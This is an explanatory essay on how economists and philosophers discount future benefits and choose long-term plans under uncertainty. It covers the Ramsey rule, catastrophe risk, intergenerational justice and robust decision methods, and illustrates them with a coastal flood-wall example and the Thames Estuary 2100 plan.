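The choice of η can have equally strange results. Dasgupta tried Stern's values in a simple model in which all wealth earns 4 percent a year, and found that each generation should save 97 percent of its income for its richer successors. The figure falls to 49 percent if η is raised to 2, and to 32 percent if it is raised to 3. Dasgupta therefore favours values of about 2 to 3.

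### Growth that nobody can promise

The premise that later people will be richer depends on g, which is a forecast. Gollier takes it from a 2018 study by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and Nordhaus, who combined the probability forecasts of 13 experts. They expected world output per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If growth follows a bell curve with those values, there is a 90 percent chance that it will average between 0.3 and 3.9 percent. People in 2100 would be between 1.3 and 34 times as rich as people in 2010, with a middle estimate of 6.6 times. The chance that they would be poorer is about 2.8 percent, and the chance of a decline of 1 percent a year or worse is about 1 in 400.

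Those last two figures are much less reliable than the middle estimate, because they depend on the shape of the curve far from anything the experts have seen. Tetlock's border forecasters were only slightly better than the base rate after 25 years, and these forecasts extend 90 years. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, sees no deep reason to project past returns on investment into the distant future, since the industrial revolution began only about two centuries ago and spread slowly. Several economies in sub-Saharan Africa shrank between 1970 and 2000. Dasgupta asks what discount rate officials there should have used in 1970 if they had foreseen this, and mentions that American friends of his find examples of shrinking economies unrealistic.

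### A small chance of decline

Suppose planners expect one of two futures. Consumption per person may grow by 2 percent a year for a century, reaching 7.4 times today's level, or shrink by 1 percent a year, falling to 37 percent of today's level. The planners set δ at zero and η at 2, and consider a project certain to deliver $1,000 in 100 years.

In the growing future, the discount rate is 4 percent a year, and the $1,000 is worth $18 today. In the shrinking future, the rate is 2 × −1 percent, or −2 percent a year, and the $1,000 is worth $7,389 today because it goes to people much poorer than those who paid. The planners weight each value by its probability and add the two. They can then find the single discount rate that gives the same total.

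| Chance of decline | Present value of a sure $1,000 | Equivalent discount rate | Share of the value from the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $18 | 4.0% | 0 |
| 1% | $92 | 2.4% | 80.3% |
| 5% | $387 | 0.95% | 95.5% |
| 15% | $1,124 | −0.1% | 98.6% |

If the chance of decline is 5 percent, later people will on average be about seven times as rich as people today, but about 95 percent of the project's value comes from the case in which they are poor. The discount rate reaches zero when the chance of decline is about 13 percent. Raising the chance from 1 to 5 percent makes the project four times as valuable, and planners could not tell from any historical record which figure was right.

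Gollier applies the same reasoning to the bell curve of the experts' forecasts and finds that their spread lowers the discount rate for a sure benefit in 90 years from 4.2 to 2.4 percent. The standard deviation he quotes would lower it to about 2.0 percent.

The effect grows with distance in time. If the chance of decline is 5 percent, the equivalent discount rate is 3.6 percent for a benefit ten years away, 2.7 percent at fifty years and −0.5 percent at two hundred. Weitzman explains that over long periods, compounding at a high rate reduces the present value in the good futures almost to nothing, so the overall rate moves towards the lowest possible one. British guidance follows this idea. In 2024 it set a rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and, after further steps, 1 percent beyond 300 years. American guidance has changed more abruptly, with the main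 rate falling to 2 percent in 2023 after decades at 7 percent. A presidential order of January 2025 restored the older guidance.

Dasgupta sees no reason why growth should stay constant for centuries, as the case for a falling discount rate assumes. He therefore did not answer Weitzman's survey, published in 2001, which asked economists for the single best rate for distant environmental benefits and drew 2,160 answers. If each year's growth is instead an independent draw, good and bad years largely cancel, and the rate stays the same however distant the benefit. Gollier calculates that ordinary yearly swings in growth lower a rate of 4 percent only to 3.82 percent. The disagreement is about whether a bad period makes later bad periods more likely. A failed harvest or a short recession may not, but the loss of an ice sheet or a working government could depress consumption for generations.

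Sudden catastrophes can lower the discount rate even when each year's growth is independent of growth in other years. Using a model by the economist Robert Barro, Gollier adds a 1 percent chance each year that consumption halves, and the rate falls from 3.82 to 0.71 percent. A yearly chance of 0.1 percent gives a rate of 3.5 percent, and a chance of 2 percent gives −2.3 percent. A sure $1,000 in a century is worth $30 today if the yearly chance is 0.1 percent and $490 if it is 1 percent. As with nuclear war, even a century without a catastrophe would leave planners unsure which chance is right.

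Barro's model also helps explain why safe investments have paid only about 1 percent a year after inflation while shares have paid much more. That is some evidence that investors fear rare catastrophes. But those returns could have other causes, and investors have no better record of such events than anyone else.

### When the benefit arrives

So far the project has paid the same in both futures, but real projects rarely do. The next table keeps the 5 percent chance of decline and compares projects that all pay $1,000 on average.

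| Project | Pays if consumption grows | Pays if it declines | Present value | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only in good times | $1,053 | 0 | $18 | 4.0% |
| Rises and falls with income | $1,050 | $52 | $38 | 3.3% |
| Pays the same either way | $1,000 | $1,000 | $387 | 0.95% |
| Pays only in the decline | 0 | $20,000 | $7,389 | −2.0% |

Benefits that arrive only in good times are worth less because they go to people who already have plenty. A faster railway is one example, since people travel more when they are rich. Gollier estimates from American data that when income rises by 1%, the value of rail transport rises by more than 2%, while the value of hospital care falls slightly. Food stores, earthquake-proof buildings and flood defences should be closer to hospital care, provided the disaster they protect against is also what makes people poor.

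Fleurbaey and Zuber argue from this that policies to limit climate change should have a negative discount rate, since they help most when the climate turns out badly. They add that climate change may hurt the poorest people most, which can lower the rate a lot even if growth is certain. If a tenth of a project's benefits in 100 years go to people who consume half of today's average, and the rest go to people who consume 7.4 times that average, the equivalent discount rate falls from 4 to about 0.9 percent. Fleurbaey and Zuber conclude that in the long run the rate should reflect the worst case for the most disadvantaged.

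However, cutting emissions may help most in futures where people are rich. This happens if the biggest unknown is how fast the economy will grow, because a richer world will emit more and suffer larger damages. Simon Dietz, Gollier and Louise Kessler simulated this in 2018 and found that the benefits of cutting emissions rose roughly in line with income, as in the table's second row. Gollier attributes the result mainly to the model's assumption that damages are proportional to output. The case for a negative rate is stronger if the climate itself is the main source of doubt, but which of the two unknowns matters more remains unsettled.

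A negative discount rate is a reason to spend more in total on later people, but it does not make every project worthwhile. If one sea wall returns 3 percent a year and another returns nothing, a council with money for only one should build the first.

### Averages and the people behind them

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of applying a figure that describes a group to the group's members. In *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, the political theorist Rendall (2019) argues that people commit it when they discount the future because later people will be richer on average. The economist Thomas Schelling had already warned that many victims of climate change would be poorer than the present inhabitants of rich countries, even if the average person were richer. In Rendall's view, Schelling then made the same mistake about possible futures, treating later people as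 rich because they are rich in most of those futures.

He illustrates this with Bill, who faces a thousand days of severe pain. The health service has mistakenly decided to treat Bill instead of giving ten million healthy people a chocolate each. The chocolates contain a vaccine against a virus that has a 1 in 100 chance of mutating, and if it does, it will kill all ten million. Even allowing for the virus, those people are on average much better off than Bill, so he might conclude that he can keep quiet about the mistake. But the vaccine matters only if the virus mutates, and in that case they would die without it. The expected loss is 100,000 lives.

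The charge is fair against anyone who puts average growth into the Ramsey rule. In the example with a 5 percent chance of decline, average growth is 1.85 percent a year, so the rule gives a discount rate of 3.7 percent and a present value of $25 for the $1,000, instead of $387. The charge does not apply to economists who calculate each future separately, as Gollier and Weitzman do, and Rendall exempts Weitzman by name.

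Rendall's own method goes further. For each possible future, planners would ignore benefits to people who would be much better off than the present generation anyway, unless providing those benefits required no sacrifice. They would count all other gains and losses, perhaps giving some extra weight to their own generation, and then multiply by that future's probability. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that emissions leave the world poorer than today's rich countries for 100,000 years, with three billion people living in each century. Rendall calculates that this means 30 billion expected cases of impoverishment.

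In the $1,000 example, Rendall's method changes little because the growing future supplies only $17 of the $387. It matters more for projects that would help only the rich, which it gives no value if they cost anything. Its weakness is that someone slightly better off than the present generation counts almost in full and someone "much better off" counts for nothing, but Rendall does not say where the boundary lies. The Ramsey rule avoids this jump by reducing the weight gradually.

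### The dismal theorem

An extra dollar is worth more in a worse future, and the usual formula sets no upper limit on its value. Weitzman's "dismal theorem", from another 2009 paper, follows from this. With η at 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption is ten times lower. Suppose each disaster that leaves consumption ten times lower than the one before is only 50 times less likely. Each then adds twice as much to the dollar's present value as the one before, and the total grows without limit, as the average size of wars does under a heavy tail. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the present generation should give up almost everything to provide one sure extra dollar for later people.

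Weitzman thought that scarce evidence makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve implies, because planners have few observations for estimating how widely outcomes can vary and so remain unsure of that spread. For climate change, he put the chance of more than 10°C of warming over two centuries at about 5 percent, and of more than 20°C at about 1 percent.

Nordhaus replied that a catastrophe on that scale would require an unusually sensitive climate, unusually severe damage, and governments unusually slow to react to an obvious danger, all at the same time. He thought Weitzman's percentages were exaggerated, and they look more so since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its range for the climate's sensitivity in 2021. Nordhaus also observed that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids and tolerate some risk of nuclear winter, so they evidently do not place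 unlimited value on avoiding catastrophe. Rendall answers that the way governments behave is not evidence of how they should behave.

Weitzman's best response was about insurance. If one adviser says a house needs full fire cover and an equally credible one says it needs none, the owner should not choose between them at random, because wrongly going without cover is much worse than wrongly buying it. Rendall gives a similar example in which the optimists, who put the chance of extreme warming at 1 percent, are 90 percent likely to be right, and Weitzman, who puts it at 5 percent, is 10 percent likely to be right. The combined chance is 1.4 percent. Most of that comes from the optimists' own estimate, so even they have reason to worry if the loss is great enough.

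Thin-tailed uncertainty can also leave a planner without a best plan. Dasgupta studied a model in which the yearly return on wealth follows a thin-tailed distribution with an average of 4 percent, δ is 0.1 percent and η is 3. No best plan exists once the standard deviation of the return passes about 17 percent, roughly that of a stock-market index. Saving more always looks better than saving less, but a society that saved everything would consume nothing. With η at 2, the limit is about 20 percent. A whole economy's wealth is normally much steadier than its share prices, but Dasgupta thinks the uncertainty about the climate is enormous, and nobody has data from a world several degrees warmer.

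Dasgupta considers several ways to make the answer finite. Planners could leave out outcomes beyond some point, set a limit on how bad poverty can be, stop the calculation at a fixed date, or assume that the risk of extinction rises over time. He finds none of them entirely satisfactory.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that later people fall to the lowest level of consumption the planners allow for. With η at 2, that chance adds 10 cents to the present value of a sure future dollar if the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption, and $10 if it is 0.1 percent. The planner's arbitrary choice of floor therefore largely determines the present value. For someone who consumes $36,000 a year, 0.1 percent is $36 a year. Nobody could live on that, so the formula would put a value on help for people who would not be alive to receive it.

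### Poverty and extinction

The risk of extinction, by contrast, raises the discount rate. If humanity faces a constant yearly chance of dying out, planners can treat survival as certain and discount later people's well-being at that yearly chance. Dasgupta credits this result to the economist Menahem Yaari. Stern used it to justify a δ of 0.1 percent a year, which implies a 9.5 percent chance of extinction over a century. Specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated a 6 percent chance by 2100, which is a slightly lower yearly rate of about 0.08 percent. Superforecasters estimated 1 percent, or about 0.013 percent a year.

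In the $1,000 example, a 5 percent chance of lasting decline gives a present value of $387. A 5 percent chance of extinction gives $17, slightly below the $18 with no catastrophe. A planner who knows the probability of a nuclear war therefore still needs a view on whether it would leave poor survivors or none before choosing a discount rate. Most of the great catastrophes in the historical record, including the world wars, left survivors.

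Stern's extinction rate also has a modest effect beside the chance of decline. Adding 0.1 percent a year lowers the $387 to $350.

This use of the extinction rate treats the danger as fixed. If spending could cut the yearly chance of extinction from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the expected length of the human future would double from 1,000 to 2,000 years. The Ramsey rule gives no value to those extra centuries because it compares consumption only among people who are assumed to exist. How much it matters that more people come to exist is a separate ethical question, and people can disagree about it even if they agree about every probability.

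### Societies too changed for today's plans

In *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, the philosopher Minz Woo (2013) thinks Stern's 0.1 percent is too low because extinction is only one way present policies could stop mattering. People might move to other planets, or alter themselves so much that the Earth's climate hardly affected them. He calls these changes "radical societal reconstruction" and argues that planners cannot list them all or give them reliable probabilities.

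Minz Woo argues that the less likely an effect seems, the less responsibility people bear for it, and that they can reasonably ignore effects for which they bear almost none. For example, someone who calls in sick is responsible for a colleague's extra work. If the boss stays late as a result, misses a date and quarrels with her partner, the caller is much less responsible for the quarrel because they had no way to foresee it. Since the effects of policy become harder to foresee with time, he concludes that planners should give later well-being a steadily smaller weight.

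Minz Woo faces two objections. Derek Parfit held that planners should account for uncertainty directly instead of discounting for time. John Broome prefers to list the possible futures and weight each by its probability, and adds that discounting has absurd results. A Roman who discounted for time could have judged Caesar's wars worse than the world wars, even knowing how many people died in each. Minz Woo replies that people with limited minds cannot carry out the full calculation, and that the Roman's judgement differs from a modern one because the Roman could know so little about the twentieth century.

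Minz Woo's appeal to bounded rationality is reasonable, but his argument seems to go wrong in two places. First, multiplying an unlikely effect by its small probability already reduces its weight, so also reducing our responsibility for it counts the same doubt twice. A power company could use that principle to excuse having no plan for a blackout with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. Second, uncertainty about later people does not always make a policy matter less. In the $1,000 example, doubt about growth made the sure benefit about twenty times more valuable. Minz Woo mainly considers changes that would make a climate policy irrelevant, but a society could also change in ways that left its people poorer and more exposed to the weather.

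His proposed method for setting δ also relies on the probabilities he distrusts. He would estimate the chance of radical change over periods shorter than a century and extend a smooth curve through those points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that predictions do not all become less certain at a constant rate. Some become safer with time, such as the prediction that a particular resource will have run out.

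Part of his idea is still useful as advice about particular projects. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that the residents abandon the coastal town for good. After a century, there is a 39 percent chance that nobody needs the wall. The council should reduce its estimate of the wall's benefits to account for this. The same reduction would be wrong for a store of nuclear waste, which will still be dangerous if the town's residents leave.

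### What richer or poorer descendants are owed

Discount rates are used to value a benefit to later people, but they do not determine how much the present generation has a duty to provide. Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being and give each person equal weight, whenever they live. If later people will be richer, an extra dollar does less for them, which limits what the present generation must give up, though perhaps not enough. Nordhaus calculated that Stern's assumptions would justify cutting consumption per person from $10,000 to $4,400 for a year so that it would be $130,000 rather than $129,870 from 2200 onwards.

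With a higher discount rate, the same difficulty arises, but only when more people stand to gain. At 4 percent, $130 in two hundred years is worth about 5 cents today. Rendall imagines people shrunk to five inches tall, so that the Earth could hold far more of them. If there were more than 108,000 times as many people as now, these 5-cent gains would again add up to more than the sacrifice. His view that people may refuse large sacrifices for anyone much better off is meant to avoid this result, however many people would gain.

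Prioritarians hold that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Dasgupta is sceptical that this adds anything, since a utilitarian who dislikes unequal consumption already gives more weight to the poor. In the Ramsey rule, extra priority for the worse off works much like a higher η. How a higher η affects later generations depends on whether anyone might be poorer than people are today. If growth is certain, raising η from 2 to 3 raises the discount rate from 4 to 6 percent, so richer descendants count for less. If there is a 5 percent chance of decline, the same increase in η lowers the rate from 0.95 percent to about zero, so the future counts for more. A planner who cares a great deal about inequality should therefore spend much more on protecting later people from ruin than on making them richer.

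The sufficiency view holds that everyone should have enough for a decent life, and that people today owe later generations little or nothing beyond that. Growth would then end most duties to later people. If consumption fell to 37 percent of today's level, someone who now has $36,000 would have about $13,000, which may be enough, and someone who now has $3,000 would have about $1,100, which probably is not. Rendall objects that the view can require unlimited spending on anyone just below the threshold for a decent life, for instance on tiny improvements for people with incurable illnesses, until everyone else has sunk to that threshold.

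Rendall's earlier article, *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster* (2011), combined sufficiency with extra priority for the worst off. Planners would minimise expected deprivation, which depends on how many people might fall below the threshold, how likely that is and how far they would fall. He also suggested that the present generation could pay for prevention by borrowing or by investing less elsewhere, passing much of the bill to richer descendants. This is fair if prevention works and growth continues. But a fixed debt must be repaid even if the future is poor. If a town borrowed for its wall and then lost its industry to a war, its poorest generation would have to make the payments.

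The American philosopher John Rawls asked what people would agree to if they did not know which generation they belonged to. Under his just savings principle, each generation saves at the rate it would want all earlier ones to have followed. Poor societies may save less. Saving is meant to establish just institutions, and once they exist, a generation's duty is to maintain them and their material base. Rawls did not apply his better-known rule, that inequalities should benefit the worst off, to relations between generations. Under that rule, no generation could be asked to save for a richer one, and growth might never have started. Dasgupta notes that some readers take Rawls to imply infinite inequality aversion, under which the best plan keeps consumption constant across generations.

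Whether later people will be richer matters less under Rawls's principle than it does for utilitarians. A generation that has courts, elections and a working state need not make its successors wealthier, but it must not let those institutions collapse. A war that destroyed them would violate the principle even if incomes recovered within a few decades.

### Whether anyone can calculate enough

Both sufficiency and just savings seem to require an amount that counts as enough. Hendlin (2014), in *The Threshold Problem in Intergenerational Justice*, argues that nobody can calculate it. These theories set a minimum that the present generation must pass on, and a generation that leaves exactly that minimum leaves nothing extra in case ecosystems shift abruptly into a new state, technologies fail to appear, or people's needs change.

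Hendlin imagines five generations. The second inherits better technology and a somewhat damaged environment, considers this a good exchange, and passes on the same exchange to the third. By the fourth generation, the climate has become less predictable, and the inherited technology no longer makes up for the damage. If the fourth still follows the rule of trading environmental damage for better technology, the fifth may lack the natural resources to keep the technology going. The rule would then have led to disaster, even though each generation would have approved it from its own experience.

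He recommends that societies devote more to protecting the environment than any minimum requires, and keep reducing known harms as they learn more. He points out that protecting nature too little is the worse error, because it can end in shortages and crisis, while protecting it too much wastes some effort.

This is a good argument against saving the bare minimum. It is a weaker argument against thresholds, since engineers who cannot calculate the highest possible flood still choose a wall height and add a margin. Hendlin's advice also needs some threshold, or nobody could say how much protection is more than the minimum. Saving too much also harms people who are poor today if it takes money from them. That harm would matter less if rich countries paid for most of the protection, as Rendall urges for climate change.

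### What "better off" measures

When economists say that later people will be better off, they usually mean that consumption or output per person will be higher. Capital in the Ramsey models in principle includes forests and knowledge as well as factories, but growth forecasts extrapolate from output figures, which leave out most of what people get from nature without paying.

Hendlin describes two schools of thought. Supporters of weak sustainability, such as the economist Robert Solow, think a generation may use up natural resources if it leaves equally valuable machines, skills and technology in their place. Supporters of strong sustainability think nothing can replace some parts of nature, such as the ozone layer. Descendants who are seven times as rich are almost certainly better off on the first view, but could be worse off on the second. Rendall similarly says that severe warming might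 damage people's lives in ways that extra consumption could not make up for.

Economists can partly account for this by letting the value of scarce goods rise over time. If people will value a natural beach more each year as other beaches disappear, Gollier subtracts that yearly increase from the discount rate. Suppose growth is certain, the discount rate is 4 percent and the beach's value rises by 2 percent a year. Then $1,000 worth of beach at today's prices, if it still exists in a century, has a present value of $135 instead of $18. The rate of increase depends on how easily later people can find a substitute. A council deciding whether to replace its beach with a concrete wall therefore has to guess what its residents will accept as a substitute in a hundred years.

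## Choosing long-run plans without reliable probabilities

Suppose a coastal council must build a flood defence but cannot learn the odds of a great flood. It can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall with land kept free behind it so that a later council can raise the wall. The table gives the total loss from each plan in three possible futures, in millions of pounds at today's value, counting construction, land and flood damage.

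| Plan | Mild | Middling | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| High wall | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Raisable wall | 20 | 45 | 80 |

The raisable wall costs 10 more than the low wall if the sea barely rises, because the town gives up the use of the land. It saves 120 if the sea rises a lot.

A council with reliable probabilities could choose the plan with the lowest average loss. Suppose only the mild and severe futures are possible, and let p be the chance of the severe one. The average loss is 10 + 190p for the low wall, 20 + 60p for the raisable wall and 60 + 10p for the high wall. The low wall is best if p is below about 7.7 percent, the raisable wall if p is between 7.7 and 80 percent, and the high wall if p is above 80 percent. If the two possible futures were instead the middling and severe ones, the low wall would stop being best at 4 percent. The council therefore doesn't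 need an exact figure, but an engineer who puts p at 3 percent and one who puts it at 10 percent would recommend different walls, and tide measurements could not settle in time which of them was right.

### Rules that use no probabilities

A council that follows the maximin rule compares only each plan's worst possible loss. Those losses are 200 for the low wall, 70 for the high wall and 80 for the raisable one, so the council builds the high wall. Compared with the raisable wall, the high wall's loss is 40 greater in the mild future and 15 greater in the middling one, but 10 smaller in the severe one. The council would still choose the high wall if the severe future had only a one-in-a-million chance.

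The result also depends on which futures the council lists. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study projecting that seas around Britain will rise by 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and, in its "reasonable worst-case scenario", by more than 15 metres by 2300. If the council added a future in which the sea destroys the town whatever the council builds, the cheapest wall would have the smallest worst-case loss, so a council using maximin would switch from the highest wall to the lowest.

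Defenders of maximin reply that it suits only some decisions. John Rawls, who used it for choosing the basic rules of a society, thought it reasonable when three conditions hold: the odds are unreliable, people care little about doing better than the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to an outcome they could not accept. The town does not meet these conditions well, since its residents care whether they pay 20 or 60, and a loss of 80 is hardly unacceptable if a loss of 70 is tolerable. Maximin is more persuasive when a cheap precaution would prevent the end of the town.

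Leonard Savage, who set out the standard theory of choice, also suggested comparing plans by regret. A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its loss and the smallest loss any available plan would have brought in that future. Under minimax regret, the council picks the plan whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if mild | Regret if middling | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
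|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| High wall | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Raisable wall | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The raisable wall wins easily, although it is not the best plan in any of the three futures. But regret depends on which other plans are available. Suppose the council could also move the town inland, at a loss of 150 in the mild and middling futures but only 25 in the severe one, when the national government would pay most of the bill. The largest regret from moving is 140, so the council rejects it. But the smallest possible loss in the severe future is now 25, which raises the raisable wall's largest regret to 55 while the high wall's stays at 50. The council therefore switches to the high wall because of a plan it rejects.

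A defender can say that the switch is reasonable because the new plan shows how much the town could have saved. Regret also matches how later residents and journalists will judge the council, by asking what else it could have done. Neither point seems strong enough to justify the switch, since having the option to move the town does not change how much the town would lose with either wall in any future.

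### Weighing hope against fear

The American law professor Daniel Farber looked for a method that government agencies could use. American guidance from 2003, which is in force again, tells regulators to lay out scenarios when they cannot estimate the odds, but hardly says what to do with them. Among several tools, Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, favours a weighted average of the best and worst cases:

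score = α × worst loss + (1 − α) × best loss

α runs from 0, for a complete optimist, to 1, for someone who follows maximin. At α = 0.5 the low wall scores 105, the high wall 65 and the raisable wall 50, so the council chooses the raisable wall, which has the lowest score. Farber likes the method because it takes only simple arithmetic and leaves officials with three questions that the public can follow: which best case is plausible enough to consider, which worst case is plausible enough to consider, and how cautious to be.

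A sceptic could say that α is just a probability. Each wall does best in the mild future and worst in the severe one, so the scores are the earlier averages with α in place of p, and the low wall again scores best when α is below 7.7 percent. An official who sets α at 10 percent builds the same wall as one who thinks the severe future has a 10 percent chance. Farber answers that α expresses an attitude, the balance between hopes and fears, and that elected officials should make that judgement openly instead of leaving it buried in experts' calculations. This is a good reason to publish α, but it gives officials no way to show that 10 percent is better than 5.

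The method also ignores everything between the extremes. If the low wall's loss in the middling future rose from 40 to 190, its score would not change. Farber mentions a variant that adds the average of the better-understood middle outcomes, but to use it the council would need to know more about the odds of those outcomes.

### Sets of probabilities

Planners often know something about the odds but cannot settle on one number. They can work with a set of probabilities instead, as the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The planner calculates each plan's average result under every probability in the set and chooses the plan whose worst average is best.

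If the engineers agree only that p lies between 2 and 10 percent, the worst averages are 29 for the low wall, 26 for the raisable wall and 61 for the high wall, so the council builds the raisable wall. If they can narrow the range to between 2 and 5 percent, the council builds the low wall, because its worst average is 19.5, compared with 23 for the raisable wall. Unlike maximin, this rule does not make the council treat a remote disaster as certain.

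Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences meet certain conditions behave as if they followed the maxmin rule, choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities is highest. The most distinctive condition concerns hedging. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and someone is indifferent between a £100 bet on red and a £100 bet on blue. Splitting the stake between the two pays £50 whichever colour is drawn, and the condition requires the person to find this at least as good as either bet. A risk-neutral person who assigned a single probability to each colour would gain nothing from hedging.

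Farber describes a well-known experiment in which people prefer to bet on an urn they know is half red and half blue, rather than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because someone who thinks the unknown urn has fewer red balls than blue should prefer that urn when betting on blue. Farber thinks the preference can be a mistake in a laboratory, where people know exactly what could happen, but reasonable outside it. If two good models of a situation disagree completely, something that neither includes may be happening, as if the urn also contained green balls.

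Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) object in *Tough enough?* that the rule still gives too much weight to extreme probabilities. Suppose the town knows so little that it cannot rule out any assignment of probabilities to the three futures. Compared with the first raisable design, a second one loses 75 instead of 45 in the middling future and 79 instead of 80 in the severe one. The rule favours the second design, even though it loses only 1 less in the severe future and 30 more in the middling one.

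One reply is that complete ignorance is rare. If the council is sure that each future has at least a 10 percent chance, the worst averages are 70.5 for the original design and 72.7 for the second, so the original is the better choice. The reply works, but it makes the choice depend heavily on the exact limits placed on the probabilities, which evidence seldom settles.

### Robust decision making, step by step

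Analysts at RAND turned the search for robust plans into a procedure called robust decision making. In a 2000 study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert used it to ask when a government that taxes carbon emissions should also subsidise energy-saving technology.

1. They built a computer model in which many different households and firms decide how much energy to use, and those decisions affect the economy and later policy.
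2. They chose three plans to compare: a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain number in the model. Some were well known, such as the level of carbon dioxide before industry. Others, such as how much dearer energy slows growth, had only a range.
4. Because the possible combinations were too many to run, they used a search algorithm to find 1,611 that represented the rest.
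5. They identified the five uncertain numbers that mattered most to the choice, varied those, and fixed the others at their averages.
6. They scored each plan in each future by its regret.
7. They looked for the conditions that made one plan better than another. Adding a subsidy could help if users had different preferences and either the technology became cheaper at larger scale or people learned about it by adopting it.
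8. They searched the full range of combinations for cases that contradicted their findings, so that they could revise the plans and repeat the analysis.

In robust decision making, an analyst first finds the conditions under which each plan fails and then asks whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about, rather than starting with an estimate of the odds and recommending a plan from it. The town council would learn that the low wall is a mistake if the severe future has more than about an 8 percent chance. Engineers who could never agree on the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 8 percent.

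The procedure cannot find a failure that the model leaves out. A model of sea level and storms would not show that a wall might trap sewage in the town, so the council would still need scenario exercises or outside critics.

### Whether a good-enough plan is a rational choice

Analysts who use robust decision making often say that it only displays the trade-offs, but they also tend to recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the plan that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad asked whether this rule is rational. They set aside its practical record because the methods are too new and the effects of the decisions too far off for anyone to know whether it works.

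The case for robust satisficing begins with the danger of relying on one probability estimate. John Broome advises planners facing climate change to settle on their best probabilities and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a plan that is best on those probabilities could be disastrous on others that the evidence allows equally well. They use a common metaphor in which a set of probabilities is a committee and each member holds one definite view of the odds. Broome's planner consults only one member. A planner who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler judges each plan only by the member who expects the worst from it. A planner who allows any plan that some member thinks best lets one member with unusual views approve a plan. Robust satisficing is attractive because it takes account of how many members find a plan acceptable.

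Counting committee members may reintroduce probabilities. Suppose only the mild and severe futures are possible, and the council admits any p from 0.1 to 20 percent. If it spaces the members evenly along that range, the low wall is best for 38 percent of them and the raisable wall for 62 percent. If it instead assigns equal numbers of members to each tenfold increase in p, the low wall is best for 82 percent. Choosing how to count looks much like deciding which values of p are more likely. Savage had already pointed out that assigning probabilities to the possible values of p produces a single p, their weighted average.

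Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a defence of the rule. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact probability, no member of the committee is the correct one, so the share of members who approve a plan is not the chance that the plan is right. But advocates of robust decision making often write that the probabilities are "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The defence also fails when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, as they usually do, because exactly one of those futures will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of hidden probabilities harder to answer in that case, and the charge does seem correct.

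The way of counting doesn't affect every choice, however. Suppose the town can accept an average loss of up to 30. The low wall meets this limit when p is below 10.5 percent, and the raisable wall meets it when p is below 16.7 percent. Everyone who accepts the low wall therefore also accepts the raisable one, so the raisable wall wins under any way of counting. But the result depends on the limit. The low wall wins if the limit is below about 24.6, so the council has to defend the limit it chooses.

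Mogensen and Thorstad ask why planners should settle for acceptable plans instead of counting how often each plan is best. They think Simon's satisficing gives little support for settling, because it was a rule for when to stop searching, whereas robust decision making compares plans that have already been identified. They think an analogy with voting gives a better argument. If each committee member votes only for a favourite, similar plans can split the vote. If all votes count equally, two nearly identical raisable walls might each get 31 percent of the votes, and the low wall would win with 38 percent. If members could approve every plan they found acceptable, both raisable walls would beat the low wall.

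This argument works only if the standard of acceptability is fixed. Analysts usually define it by regret, so adding an unwanted plan, such as moving the town, can again change which plan is chosen. Lempert and colleagues at RAND defend regret because planners want to avoid choices that look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that a disaster doesn't become acceptable just because every alternative would also have led to it.

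Someone following robust satisficing might choose an acceptable plan over another that is better in every future, so planners should rule out such choices separately. Other voting methods also avoid vote-splitting but need no threshold of acceptability. Mogensen and Thorstad see this as the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing, and they leave open whether it can be overcome.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

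With all these rules, planners choose a plan once, but the raisable wall does well because a later council can choose again. Adaptive pathways are plans built around such later choices. Planners map out several sequences of measures and agree in advance on a trigger, a measurement they will use to decide when to take the next step. They also protect whatever the later steps will need, such as land.

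The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from rivers and the sea in England, published it with its partners in 2012. The estuary has 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates. The largest, the Thames Barrier, closes when forecasters expect a tide that could overtop the walls upstream. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often, which leaves less time to maintain it. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* cites guidance that it should not close more than 50 times a year. Raising the upstream walls lets more high tides pass safely, so the barrier can close less often.

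The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century, including improving the present barrier, adding areas that store flood water, and building a new barrier at one of two sites downstream. Four of the options have very similar costs and benefits. The other three have a second set of gates and locks for ships. The agency considers these three too expensive for the sea-level rise it now projects, but it expects to need a barrier of this kind by 2120 whichever option it chooses. Until it decides, it has to secure land for every option in an area where land is in great demand. Climate London (2021) describes the plan as adaptable to more than 4 metres of sea-level rise.

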